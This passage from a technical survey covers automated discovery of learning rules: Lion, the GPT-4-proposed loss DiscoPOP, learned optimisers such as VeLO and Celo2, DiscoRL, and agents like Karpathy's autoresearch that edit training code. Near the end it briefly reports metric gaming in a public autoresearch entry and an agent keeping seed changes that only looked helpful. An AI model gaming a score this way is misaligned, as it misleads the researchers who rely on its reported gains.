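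The program selected this way had 21 lines. Automatically removing the lines that had no effect left 12. The researchers then deleted an unnecessary arcsine, hyperbolic cosine and clipping step. They also noticed that three lines squared a number, took the square root and divided the original number by the result, which gives the number's sign. The published version has six lines.

Some of this clean-up changed the rule. Two lines of the raw program update the stored average, with constants of 0.9 and 1.109. Multiplying them out gives a single running average with a coefficient of 0.998, which covers roughly the last 560 steps. Chen and colleagues describe the constants as about 0.9 and 1.1, which gives the published coefficient of 0.99 and a memory of about 100 steps, so one of Lion's default settings is partly a human choice.

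### One step with Lion and with AdamW

Lion's rule is

c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

θ ← θ − α(sign(c) + λθ)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

The term λθ is weight decay, which pulls each parameter towards zero. AdamW includes the same term but has m / (√v + ε) in place of sign(c), where v is a running average of squared gradients. Take a parameter θ = 0.5 with m = 0.10 and v = 0.04, and suppose that the next gradient is −0.30. Late in training, when Adam's correction for the first few steps no longer matters, the two optimisers make these calculations:

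| Step | AdamW (α = 0.001, λ = 0.1) | Lion (α = 0.0001, λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mix the gradient with m (β₁ = 0.9) | 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.06 | 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.06 |
| Update v (β₂ = 0.999) | 0.999 × 0.04 + 0.001 × 0.09 ≈ 0.040 | Not needed |
| Set the size of the step | 0.06 / √0.040 ≈ 0.30 | sign(0.06) = 1 |
| Add weight decay | 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Change θ | 0.5 − 0.00035 = 0.49965 | 0.5 − 0.00015 = 0.49985 |
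| Store m for the next step | 0.06 | 0.99 × 0.10 − 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.096 |

If the mixed gradient were 0.0006 instead of 0.06, Lion would take the same step, while AdamW's step would almost disappear apart from the weight decay. Because Lion's steps don't shrink with the gradient, it needs a learning rate 3 to 10 times smaller than AdamW's, and a λ larger by the same factor to keep the decay equally strong.

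People had already designed an optimiser that uses the sign, called signSGD. Lion is unusual in mixing the gradient with m twice, giving the new gradient a weight of 10% when choosing the direction but only 1% in the stored average. Chen and colleagues also tested versions that use one coefficient for both. These reached 79.5% and 79.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.1% for AdamW and 80.8% for Lion.

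Lion also saves memory by not storing v. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), a survey of optimisers for language models, puts the memory needed for one such number per parameter at about 4 gigabytes for a billion-parameter model. In one of Chen and colleagues' image experiments, AdamW needed at least 16 chips and Lion needed 8.

### Lion's gains as models grow

Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for both Lion and its competitors, so their baselines are stronger than those in many comparisons. Lion's best results are on images. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet alone reached 77.4% accuracy with Lion and 75.5% with AdamW. Heavy data augmentation, which alters the training pictures at random, reduced this gap to about 0.7 points. In an image-generation test, Lion matched AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer steps. The two were nearly equal on ResNet-50,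 an older image network.

The effect of size is less encouraging. The vision models below first trained on a much larger image collection and then on ImageNet.

| Model | Parameters | Compared with | Lion's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer L | 305 million | AdamW | 0.78 points |
| Vision transformer H | 633 million | AdamW | 0.54 points |
| Vision transformer g | 1.0 billion | Adafactor | 0.27 points |
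| Vision transformer G | 1.9 billion | Adafactor | 0.26 points |
| Language model | 1.1 billion | Adafactor | 0.7 points |
| Language model | 2.1 billion | Adafactor | 0.6 points |
| Language model | 7.5 billion | Adafactor | 0.4 points |

The vision figures are ImageNet accuracy, and the language figures are averages over 21 tests of language understanding. Adafactor is a relative of Adam that uses less memory. The vision rows don't isolate the effect of model size, because the two largest models also trained on more data and were compared with a different optimiser. Among small models trained only on ImageNet, the gain instead rose with size, from 0.6 points at 22 million parameters to 2.0 at 87 million. But the three language models all trained on the same amount of text, and their gain still fell as size increased.

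Lion and Adafactor also had the same perplexity throughout training at all three language-model sizes. Chen and colleagues say perplexity is arguably more reliable than the other tests. They suggest that optimisers differ less when datasets are very large and high-quality, which would make Lion least useful in the most expensive training runs. Batch size (the number of examples used for each update) also matters. In one image test, AdamW did best with batches of 256 and Lion with batches of 4,096.

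These figures come from Lion's own developers, but they fit the pattern in Ranganath's survey. Papers on new optimisers differ in model size, data, schedules and tuning effort, so it is often unclear whether a gain comes from the update rule. According to Ranganath, recent benchmarking studies found that reported gains can shrink when the baseline is tuned fairly or the models are larger.

### DiscoPOP, a loss function proposed by GPT-4

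Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, replaced random edits with proposals from GPT-4. They looked for a loss function for preference training, in which a language model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The key quantity, ρ, measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer:

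ρ = log(p_w / p_w⁰) − log(p_l / p_l⁰)

Here p_w and p_l are the probabilities the model assigns to the preferred and the rejected answer, and the superscript 0 marks their values before training. If training doubles the first and halves the second, ρ = log 4 ≈ 1.39. The standard human-designed loss, direct preference optimisation (DPO), is log(1 + e^(−βρ)), which falls steadily as ρ rises. The constant β controls how strongly the model is kept close to its original behaviour.

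The researchers showed GPT-4 several established losses with their scores and asked for a new one in code. The system trained a model of about 7 billion parameters with each valid proposal, keeping the settings of the DPO version. It scored the model on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, and added the result to GPT-4's prompt. After about 100 losses, the researchers tested the best ones on other tasks and chose the one they named DiscoPOP:

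loss = (1 − s) · log(1 + e^(−βρ)) + s · e^(−βρ), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−βρ/τ)) and τ = 0.05

The weight s moves from 0 to 1 as ρ rises, so the formula shifts from DPO's loss to an exponential one. Lu and colleagues point out that the combined curve is not convex, meaning that it doesn't have the simple bowl shape of most such losses. Putting in numbers with β = 0.05, the value used in the search, shows the problem:

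| ρ | DPO loss | DiscoPOP loss |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| −2.4 | 0.755 | 0.786 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 1.5 | 0.656 | 0.878 |
| 10 | 0.474 | 0.607 |

Every pair starts at ρ = 0, where a slight move towards the rejected answer lowers DiscoPOP's loss and a slight move towards the preferred answer raises it. Training in the main experiments still worked, and Lu and colleagues suggest that this shape might help by adding randomness.

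The loss function can fail at other values of β. Its formula contains ρ only in the product βρ, so reducing β from 0.05 to 0.01 makes the bad region five times wider, spanning values of ρ from about −12 to 7. At that setting, a model meant to learn to write positive film reviews got stuck writing mostly negative ones. Lu and colleagues suspect that it was caught in the dip on the left of the curve. At β = 2.5 and above, the loss spiked and training collapsed. The search had tried only β = 0.05, so its scores could not have revealed either problem.

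DiscoPOP improved only modestly on DPO. It scored 7.92 on MT-Bench, the test used in the search, against 7.89 for DPO, and ranked sixth of the seven discovered losses that the researchers listed. The top-ranked loss scored 7.98 but did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval, another test of conversation, so the search score predicted general quality poorly. On AlpacaEval, DiscoPOP's answers beat GPT-4's 13.2% of the time and DPO's did so 11.2% of the time, with an uncertainty of about one percentage point in each figure. With a correction for answer length, DiscoPOP's win rate was 14.8%, higher than the 12.8% of the researchers' own DPO model but almost the same as the 14.7% of the publicly released one. DPO was slightly better at summarisation.

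GPT-4's proposals also resembled ordinary research practice. In a smaller trial on image classification, it began with a known modification of the standard loss, tuned it, tried a squared error and then combined the two. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) instead searched over adjustable mathematical functions on simulated robot tasks, then transferred the result to language models. The transfer makes this a harder test of generality than DiscoPOP's search, which optimised the loss directly on a language-model task.

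### Reinforcement learning without the usual parts

Researchers can test whether language models can go beyond known methods by banning those methods. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) did this for reinforcement learning in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*. Many standard algorithms learn to estimate future reward and use the estimates to improve how the program chooses actions. Their search prohibited several common versions of this idea, including temporal-difference learning.

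GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus wrote the candidates by rewriting one component of a parent or combining two parents. Each candidate trained a small network on five control tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, with five random starts per task, for a total of 25 training runs. A generation took about 30 hours on four graphics processors, so a search of ten generations took about 12 days. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2's two searches ended with scores of 0.65 and 0.69, while Claude's ended with 0.37 and 0.47. The researchers continued with only GPT-5.2's two winners.

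Both winners learn a model of how the environment responds to actions and use it to plan a few steps ahead. One trains the network to imitate the resulting plans, and the other adjusts it directly by gradient descent through the simulated steps. Planning with a learned model is also familiar. Sygkounas and colleagues describe the algorithms as new combinations of existing mechanisms rather than fundamentally new forms of update.

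They tested the two on ten tasks, five of them new, against four standard algorithms including PPO and SAC. The better evolved algorithm beat the best standard one on three tasks, tied on two and lost on five. Among the new tasks, it scored 248 against 95 in Swimmer and 1,604 against 4,595 in Walker2d. These scores probably overstate how well the evolved algorithms perform, because they come after an extra round of tuning and use the best point in each training run. The evolved algorithms often lost some performance by the end.

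When the researchers added temporal-difference learning back to one of the winners, peak scores fell on all three tasks they tried, but results varied less between runs.

### Small searches for optimisers in 2025 and 2026

Searching for an optimiser no longer needs a large laboratory. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) used about 13 hours on a single older graphics processor. Its candidates are weighted sums of up to four standard terms, such as the gradient, its sign and Adam's update. The winning rule was

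θ ← θ − α(0.73 · sign(g) + 3.63 · m / (√v + ε))

In a final comparison on three sets of small images, the winning rule scored 0.895 and Adam scored 0.872. The search had selected rules by their accuracy on test images that also counted in the final comparison, so the gain is probably overstated. The winning rule also came with its own learning-rate schedule, which may explain part of the result. Lion was not among the baselines. These results come from one search on small networks, with final runs of 1,000 steps.

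Finkelstein and Brum (2026), in *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules*, worked at an even smaller scale, with tiny networks that learned mathematical formulas in 10 passes over the data. They ran a separate search for each of the 30 combinations of ten formulas and three networks. The searches beat the best tuned standard optimiser in 25 cases. The summed error across those 25 cases fell by 44%, but nearly all of that sum comes from one formula with very large errors.

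The baselines were weaker than this suggests. Finkelstein and Brum tried many settings for each standard optimiser, but the highest learning rate they allowed for Adam was 0.0001, a tenth of its usual value. At that rate, 10 passes may have been too few to train the networks well, and Adam was not the best baseline in any of the 30 cases. Each search also chose its rule on the same problem used for its final score, so the 25 wins show that rules can fit individual problems, but not that any one rule works generally. Four of the five failures were on the largest network.

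### The limits set by the search space

Some of the credit for each result belongs to the people who set up the search. Bello and colleagues supplied running averages in a fixed form, so their search could not have produced Lion's double mixing. Chen and colleagues removed that restriction but kept others. Their functions work on single numbers or treat a whole array as one long vector, and they do not include matrix multiplication. The search that found Lion therefore could not have found Muon, which works on whole weight matrices.

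Chen and colleagues tried adding loops and conditional statements to their evolutionary search and saw no improvement, probably because random edits rarely made good use of them. Language models write candidates as ordinary code, so they should be better at using loops and conditionals. So far, however, DiscoPOP and the reinforcement-learning winners are new combinations of published methods.

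## Experiments in which the learning rule is a trained network

The searches for optimisers and loss functions produced code that people could read and simplify. Some researchers instead train a neural network to serve as the learning rule. A network can represent rules that nobody could write in a few lines, but the result is no longer readable. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning or optimisers.

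### How a network can serve as an update rule

Adam turns its running averages m and v into a parameter change with a fixed formula. A learned optimiser keeps the averages and replaces the formula. PyLO's *Background*, the documentation of a software library for learned optimisers, describes a typical step. The program updates its running averages, adds the gradient, the parameter's current value and the time since training began, and rescales all these numbers to a common size. A small network converts them into a direction d and a magnitude s, and the parameter changes by

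θ ← θ − b · d · e^(as)

where a and b are constants. The same small network handles every parameter separately, so an optimiser trained on small models can also run on large ones.

The outer loop trains this network on tasks such as fitting a small image classifier. It can use a meta-gradient, computed by differentiating the classifier's loss through every step of its training, or evolution strategies, which test random changes to the optimiser's weights.

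### Why long training runs cause trouble

The earlier example of learning a single learning rate, with the loss ½θ², is enough to show the problem with meta-gradients. After T steps instead of one, the derivative of the final loss with respect to α is

−T(1 − α)^(2T−1) θ₀²

With θ₀ = 1 and T = 100, the derivative at α = 0.1 is about −0.00000008, so the outer loop gets almost no signal. At α = 2.1, where training diverges, the derivative is about 17 billion.

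Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, derive the same kind of product for models with many parameters. They also trained a small network with Adam for 40 steps at learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, and got drastically different models. When results are this sensitive, the derivative at one setting is a poor guide even to nearby settings.

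Computing a meta-gradient also takes a lot of memory, because it requires storing the intermediate results of every training step. The usual remedy is to split the run into short windows, but this biases the meta-gradient because it ignores a step's effects after its window ends. When Metz and colleagues used short windows to learn Adam's learning rate, the rate started near the best value and moved away from it.

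Evolution strategies average over many nearby settings, so they work better on sensitive runs. But they need a lot of computation, and short windows bias them too. Persistent evolution strategies correct this bias, but they gave very noisy estimates on a long task in *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (2023).

Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, reduced the memory and time needed to compute exact meta-gradients. The calculation repeatedly multiplies a vector v by H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Since H is symmetric, vH and Hv contain the same numbers, and a program can compute Hv without storing most of the intermediate results. Computing Hv instead of vH cut the memory for those results by up to 95% and running time by up to 25%. DiscoRL relied on the technique.

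### Learned Policy Gradient

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) tested whether an outer loop could find a substitute for values, the estimates of future reward that most reinforcement-learning algorithms rely on. The agent outputs probabilities for its actions and a vector y of 30 numbers, to which the researchers gave no meaning.

The learning rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), is a recurrent network that works backwards through a stretch of the agent's experience. For each moment it takes in:

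- the reward, and whether the episode ended
- the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count
- the probability that the agent gave to the action it took
- the vector y now and at the next moment

It outputs a number p, which determines how much to raise or lower the probability of that action, and a target ŷ for the vector. The agent's parameters then change in proportion to

p · ∇log π(action) − c · ∇D(y, ŷ)

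where π(action) is the action's probability, D measures how far y is from its target, and c is a constant. LPG never receives the agent's observations or the identity of the action, so it can train agents for games with different screens and controls.

At the start, the prediction y has no influence on what the agent does. It becomes useful only once LPG has learned both what to predict and how to use the prediction, which makes the outer training hard. To keep it stable, Oh and colleagues had to penalize extreme outputs and tune each agent's learning rate automatically. A simpler version with an ordinary value estimate built in trained smoothly but produced a worse rule.

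The researchers trained LPG on 15 toy environments, mostly small grids with objects to collect. It beat A2C, a standard human-designed algorithm, on most of them. They then used LPG to train agents on Atari video games, which it had not been trained on, and the agents surpassed human scores on 14 games. A2C still did better overall on Atari, and people had to choose settings such as the learning rate for the new games. LPG also partly rediscovered the idea of a value function, since a simple regression could recover ordinary values from y.

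Its Atari results improved as the number of toy environments grew, which suggested that more and harder environments would produce a better rule.

### DiscoRL

Five years later, a Google DeepMind team tried this at much larger scale and published the result in *Nature*. The DiscoRL rule is again a network that starts with random weights and sets targets for an agent's actions and for predictions without a preset meaning (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, on the project's website, *disco rl*). It has less freedom than LPG in one respect, because the agents also learn a conventional value estimate with a loss function that people wrote (Luo, 2026, *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*).

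The outer loop ran hundreds of agents in parallel, each in its own environment, and combined their meta-gradients to improve the shared rule. The team trained two versions of the rule, Disco57 on 57 Atari games and Disco103 on those games plus two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30.

Oh and colleagues found that DiscoRL beat or matched the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks. The Atari result shows that the rule can train new agents well, but it doesn't test transfer, because the rule was optimised on the same games. ProcGen and DMLab-30 are better tests of transfer for Disco57, which wasn't discovered using them, and Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban are better tests for both versions. DiscoRL performed well in these environments, even though they have very different observations and actions. Adding more varied and complex environments to the discovery process improved the rule,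 as the LPG results had suggested.

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) puts the compute for Disco103 at 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. The best version of Disco57 came after about 600 million steps in each game, or about 34 billion in total. This is a lot of compute for a single experiment but little compared with the amount used to train a frontier language model.

### Independent tests of Disco103

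The team released Disco103's weights, so other researchers can test the rule without repeating the discovery. Gaspard compared it with DQN, a human-designed algorithm from 2015, training five agents with each method on each of six tasks:

| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
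| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

Higher scores are better, and the Seaquest difference is well within the variation between agents. Gaspard's conditions were harsh for Disco103, with small networks that received the game's memory contents instead of the screen and trained for 4 million steps, compared with 200 million in the published Atari tests. The comparison doesn't contradict the *Nature* results, but it shows that Disco103 isn't a reliable replacement for older algorithms in small experiments.

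Gaspard also trained a new rule from scratch on 16 randomly generated games, using a small budget of about 616 GPU-hours. The rule did better than its untrained starting point on every game tested, but worse than DQN on all six tasks in the table.

Luo tested Disco103 on simple tasks designed to isolate particular abilities, and its ranking varied by task. It scored 0.94 to DQN's 0.77 on a ball-catching task that never resets, but 0.73 to DQN's 0.96 on a tracking task. Disco103 also seemed to recover faster than DQN when Luo reversed a game's controls midway, but the two were learning from different amounts of stored experience. When Luo matched the amounts, DQN did slightly better.

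Disco103 keeps a memory over an agent's whole training, which helped agents learn from small rewards. Agents learned the game Catch well when Luo multiplied its rewards by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory after every update, agents no longer learned well with the smaller rewards.

Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, applied the Disco103 rule to cooperative tasks, which were not used in discovering it. In a cooking game, agents trained with MAPPO, a human-designed method, scored 18.5 with their usual partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. In a short navigation experiment, a Disco103 agent and its partner improved greatly as a team, but the agent did slightly worse than before when paired with the partner's original, untrained version, a decline that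 team scores alone would not have shown.

### VeLO, an optimiser trained at great expense

Work on learned optimisers has moved in the opposite direction, from using very large amounts of compute for training to using very little. In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained a general-purpose optimiser with about 4,000 TPU-months of compute, roughly ten times what GPT-3 took.

In VeLO, a tiny network with four units per layer calculates the change to each parameter. For each weight matrix, a larger recurrent network takes in gradient statistics, the current loss and the fraction of training completed, and generates the tiny network's weights. This lets VeLO adjust its step sizes as training proceeds. The researchers avoided the bias of short windows by running every training task to the end, and used evolution strategies to reduce the loss at the final step.

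Without any tuning, VeLO trained models faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small test tasks, and more than four times faster on about half. But these tasks resembled the ones VeLO was trained on, and each took less than an hour on one chip.

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) tested VeLO on four larger tasks from an independent benchmark and found that it does have one important setting, the planned number of training steps. On a task of predicting advertisement clicks, VeLO did not reach the target training loss within the time limit when set to the full number of steps, but did when set to 75% of that number. The result was reversed on a task with molecular graphs.

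VeLO was also not consistently better than human-designed optimisers, even though Rezk and colleagues left those at their default settings. On ImageNet its training loss was 0.105, against 0.047 for Adam, but its loss on held-out images was the lowest of the six optimisers. It had the lowest training loss only on the molecular task. It also did not train faster overall, which undermines the argument that its many later users would save enough compute to make up for the compute used to train it.

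### Celo2 and its hand-designed parts

In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained an optimiser in 4.5 GPU-hours. Its network has two layers of eight units. The inputs include the gradient, the parameter's value, running averages of the gradient over three time spans, and an average of the squared gradient. They trained it on four image-classification tasks, with images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, in runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. Persistent evolution strategies let the outer loop update the network every 50 steps.

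The researchers then used Celo2 to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a task about a million times larger than any it was trained on. Training remained stable, and Celo2 did better than both VeLO and a tuned AdamW, though the researchers also call it "competitive" with these baselines, so the margin may be small. The run used about 13 billion tokens, half the usual amount for a model of this size and far less than commercial models use. Even so, the jump from the training tasks to the new task was much larger than Lion's developers attempted, and the result shows that a rule learned on tiny images can work on text.

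The network supplies only part of the complete optimiser:

| Part of Celo2 | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Raw update for most weight matrices | Trained network |
| Orthogonalisation, which evens out the strength of an update's directions | Muon |
| Rescaling each update to a standard size | Added by the researchers |
| Learning rate | Tuned for each model |
| Warm-up and decay of the learning rate | Standard human-designed schedule |
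| Weight decay | AdamW |
| Updates for word embeddings and one-dimensional parameters | AdamW |

A comparison with Muon on a 124-million-parameter model isolates the contribution of Celo2's trained network. The best version of Celo2 differs from Muon only in that it orthogonalises the network's output instead of a running average of the gradient. The final losses were nearly identical, at 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon, so the trained network did about as well as a simple average that people chose by hand.

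A version without orthogonalisation or AdamW also trained this model stably, but adding them improved it. Letting the network set the magnitude of each update as well as the direction raised the loss of a small language model from 3.81 to 3.90, and widening the network's layers from 8 units to 32 raised it to 3.87. An earlier version, Celo, also learned the schedule and failed to transfer to large tasks. Celo2's success therefore depends partly on people choosing the update magnitude and the schedule.

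Celo2 also uses more memory than Adam, storing about five numbers for every model parameter instead of three, and orthogonalisation makes training about 1.3 times slower.

### When readable rules beat network rules

Goldie and colleagues compared learning rules that are trained networks with rules written in code, using reinforcement learning. For several components of the training process, they trained a network and also asked OpenAI's o3-mini to write a rule in code, starting from a human-designed one. They tested the resulting rules in the environments used for the search and in new ones.

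| Component | Inputs | Better in the search environments | Better in new environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term that limits how far one update changes an agent's behaviour | 7 | Network | Code |
| Simple optimiser | 8 | Code | Code |
| OPEN, an optimiser with extra information about the agent's training | About 20 | Network | Network |
| OPEN with a memory | About 20 | Network | Code |

Written rules did well when they had only a few familiar inputs and a good algorithm to start from. In the first row, the language model's rules stayed close to the established method, so they probably kept its ability to work in many environments. With OPEN's longer list of inputs, o3-mini often produced code that crashed, and it never found a good way to combine the inputs. In the last row, it succeeded by using very few of the inputs and staying close to Adam, while the network had overfitted to the search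 environments.

The language model also had an advantage unrelated to readability, because the researchers tuned the learning rate of its optimisers separately for every environment, including the new ones. The researchers ran each search only once, so another run might have changed some of these results.

Goldie and colleagues could not make the comparison for LPG because no published algorithm used a prediction vector with no predefined meaning, as LPG does, so they had no starting point. They also tried to convert trained networks into formulas automatically. This generally failed for networks with more than a few inputs, and the formulas contained so many constants that they were hard to understand. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) converted a simpler network into a formula by hand.

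The advantage of networks on complicated inputs may not last, since o3-mini is far behind current models. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a search driven by language models improved on the human-designed algorithm SAC in all 17 tasks where SAC was the baseline. The median gain was 40%, but some gains were tiny, and the comparison doesn't include network rules.

### In-context learning

In all these experiments, researchers set out to train a learning rule. Language models acquired one without anyone intending it. They can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning, which readers of Byrnes's essay cited as an objection to it.

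Smaller networks can acquire a similar ability when researchers train them for it. In *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners in Restless Bandit Problems*, an outer loop trained a recurrent network on many versions of a gambling task with changing payoffs. The network could then adapt to new versions with its weights frozen, because its internal activity changed with each choice and reward. Language models acquire the ability without a separate outer loop of this kind, because they are trained to predict text, and picking up a pattern from the start of a document helps predict the rest.

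Researchers disagree about whether in-context learning is a form of gradient descent. The case that it could be rests on a short calculation. Suppose a prompt contains pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ), and a linear model y = wx starts with w = 0. One step of gradient descent on the squared error ½Σ(yᵢ − wxᵢ)² gives w = αΣxᵢyᵢ, so the prediction for a new x is

αΣyᵢ(xᵢx)

A simplified attention layer can compute this. It multiplies the new x by each earlier xᵢ, uses the product to weight yᵢ, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by α. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new x of 3 and α = 0.2, both calculations give 6, which fits the pattern y = 2x. Several such layers could carry out several steps.

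This shows that attention can work this way, but not that a language model trained on ordinary text does. The formula can also be read as the model copying the answers of similar examples. Real attention layers are more complicated than the formula, and changing the order of the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answer, though it doesn't change the sum above. Some apparent learning may also be recognition of a familiar task. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations, a model that can already translate into French needs the examples only to identify the task.

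Whichever description of in-context learning is right, developers can't inspect or replace the procedure as they could a learned optimiser. An engineer who distrusts the learned optimiser Celo2 can switch back to AdamW, but in-context learning depends on the same weights as a language model's other abilities.

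## Experiments with language-model agents that edit training code

The searches described so far could change only what their designers had marked as changeable, such as a formula or the weights of a learned optimiser. A research agent that edits a whole training program can change almost anything in it. In 2026 several groups let such agents run for days and published what the agents changed. These records help show which changes were new ways of learning and which were better settings or faster code.

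### The autoresearch loop

Karpathy released autoresearch in March 2026. It has three main files. The first prepares the data, the second defines and trains a language model of about 50 million parameters, and the third contains a person's instructions to the agent in plain English. The agent may edit only the training file, which is 630 lines long. It can't change the data loading or the scoring code, and it can't install packages (techntrek, 2026).

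Data Science Dojo describes one round of the loop. The agent reads the instructions and the training code, then makes a change. The program trains the model for five minutes and writes its output to a log, where the agent finds the peak memory use and the score. The score is the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of text it did not train on, so lower is better. If the score improved, the agent saves the edit and builds on it; otherwise it goes back to the previous version.

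According to Garry's List, every run gets the same five minutes whatever the agent changes, so an edit can improve the score by making each training step more effective or by making the steps faster. In an invented example, the agent raises a learning rate, the score improves from 0.991 to 0.989, and the agent keeps the edit. Next it adds a layer to the model. Each step now takes longer, fewer steps fit into five minutes, and the score worsens to 0.992, so the agent discards the layer, even though it might have helped in a longer run.

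Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together, the changes cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. That model was twice as deep as the one the agent experimented on, according to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, so the changes transferred at least to a somewhat larger model.

Most of the changes were small, such as adjusting constants in AdamW and adding a multiplier inside the attention calculation. Karpathy said that the improvements were real and that he had missed them when tuning by hand, but he did not consider them ground-breaking research. The agent also kept changes to the random seed, which sets the random numbers used in a run. A new seed doesn't improve the method, so these changes only appeared to help by chance. A long search can accumulate many such changes.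 If one in 50 useless edits happened to look like an improvement, 700 useless edits would yield 14 false improvements. Chance alone can't explain the 11% gain on the larger model, but the gain doesn't show which of the 20 changes were responsible.

### Comparison with classical tuning

Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the older field of automated tuning and architecture search. He replied that the old architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments.

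Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested this on Karpathy's code. They extracted 14 settings from the training file, including the model's depth, the batch size and several learning rates, and compared nine methods for improving the score. Each method had 24 hours of training time and three separate attempts. The 24 hours excluded the time language models took to write their proposals, which favoured the agents.

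Two of the classical tuners, TPE and CMA-ES, did especially well. TPE estimates which settings are common among good results and rare among bad ones, then tries more like them. CMA-ES draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution, which it moves and reshapes towards the ones that scored well. LLAMBO, one of the other methods, uses a language model to predict how well a combination of settings will do.

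| Method | Language model | What it may change | Best score (average) | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | None | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| CMA-ES | None | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Random search | None | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| LLAMBO | Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9862 | 48% |
| Agent choosing settings | Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Agent editing code | Qwen3.5-27B | Whole training file | 0.9814 | 12% |
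| Agent editing code | Claude Opus 4.6 | Whole training file | 0.9770 | 5% |
| Centaur | Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |

All methods started from about 0.991. Ferreira and colleagues attribute much of the difference to memory failures. A model too large for the graphics processor's memory crashes the run, which then produces no score. LLAMBO had the full history of crashes in its prompt but still crashed almost as often as random search. The classical tuners keep an explicit mathematical summary of earlier results, so they learned to avoid settings that crash.

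The agent that chose settings had the worst result in the table, even though it almost never crashed from running out of memory. It made such small changes that it hardly left its starting point. Its average step between experiments was about a seventh as long as TPE's.

The agents were also handicapped because they worked without tools and the researchers had switched off Qwen's reasoning mode. Three attempts per method is also very few when the differences are this small. Ferreira and colleagues extended the tests in May 2026 and added a caveat about the original results. With five attempts for the code-editing agent on Opus 4.6 and eight for TPE, the averages were 0.9753 and 0.9755, effectively a tie. Newer models may well do better.

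Centaur, the method with the best score, combines the two approaches. CMA-ES proposes every experiment, but in 30% of cases it passes its proposal and internal state to a language model, which may override the proposal. In one case CMA-ES proposed a batch of 61 examples and long-range attention in every layer. The language model changed the batch size to 64, which suits the hardware better, and the attention to short-range, which needs less memory. CMA-ES has no such information in advance. But when Qwen3.5-27B controlled 80% of the experiments instead of 30%, the score worsened from 0.9763 to 0.9902. In the extended tests, Centaur kept a small lead over TPE when it used Opus 4.6 but had none when it used two other Claude models.

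The most important result for automated design is that tuning alone roughly matched the early agent's score. TPE reached 0.977 by adjusting 14 numbers, while Karpathy's agent had reached about 0.978 in fewer than 100 experiments on similar hardware. The early autoresearch scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent can do more than tune.

### Larger searches on training recipes

A company called Recursive, which builds automated research systems, went further with the same starting code. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) compares its system with autoresearch@home, a public project in which dozens of people and hundreds of their agents worked on the task together. After Recursive removed some minor metric gaming from the project's best entry, that entry scored 0.9372. Recursive's own solution scored 0.9109. (Both ran on a newer chip that fits more training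 into five minutes, so the scores can't be compared with those in the table above.)

The improvement came from many changes, including extra loss terms, different weight-decay schedules and new compiler settings. One of the largest gains came from a richer memory for short stretches of text, a change to the model itself rather than its settings. In another experiment, the system started from a plain transformer trained with AdamW and lowered the score from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the public project's entry. Recursive cautions that the underlying language models' training data may have included many of the public techniques, so the system did not necessarily rediscover them.

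Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, provide a more detailed record of where such gains come from. They gave each agent a specialism, such as architecture, optimisation or data, and a shared log of everything the others had tried. People set up the tasks and did not intervene once a search had started. The agents ran 1,197 trials on three tasks:

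| Task | Measure | Start | End | Trials | Improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
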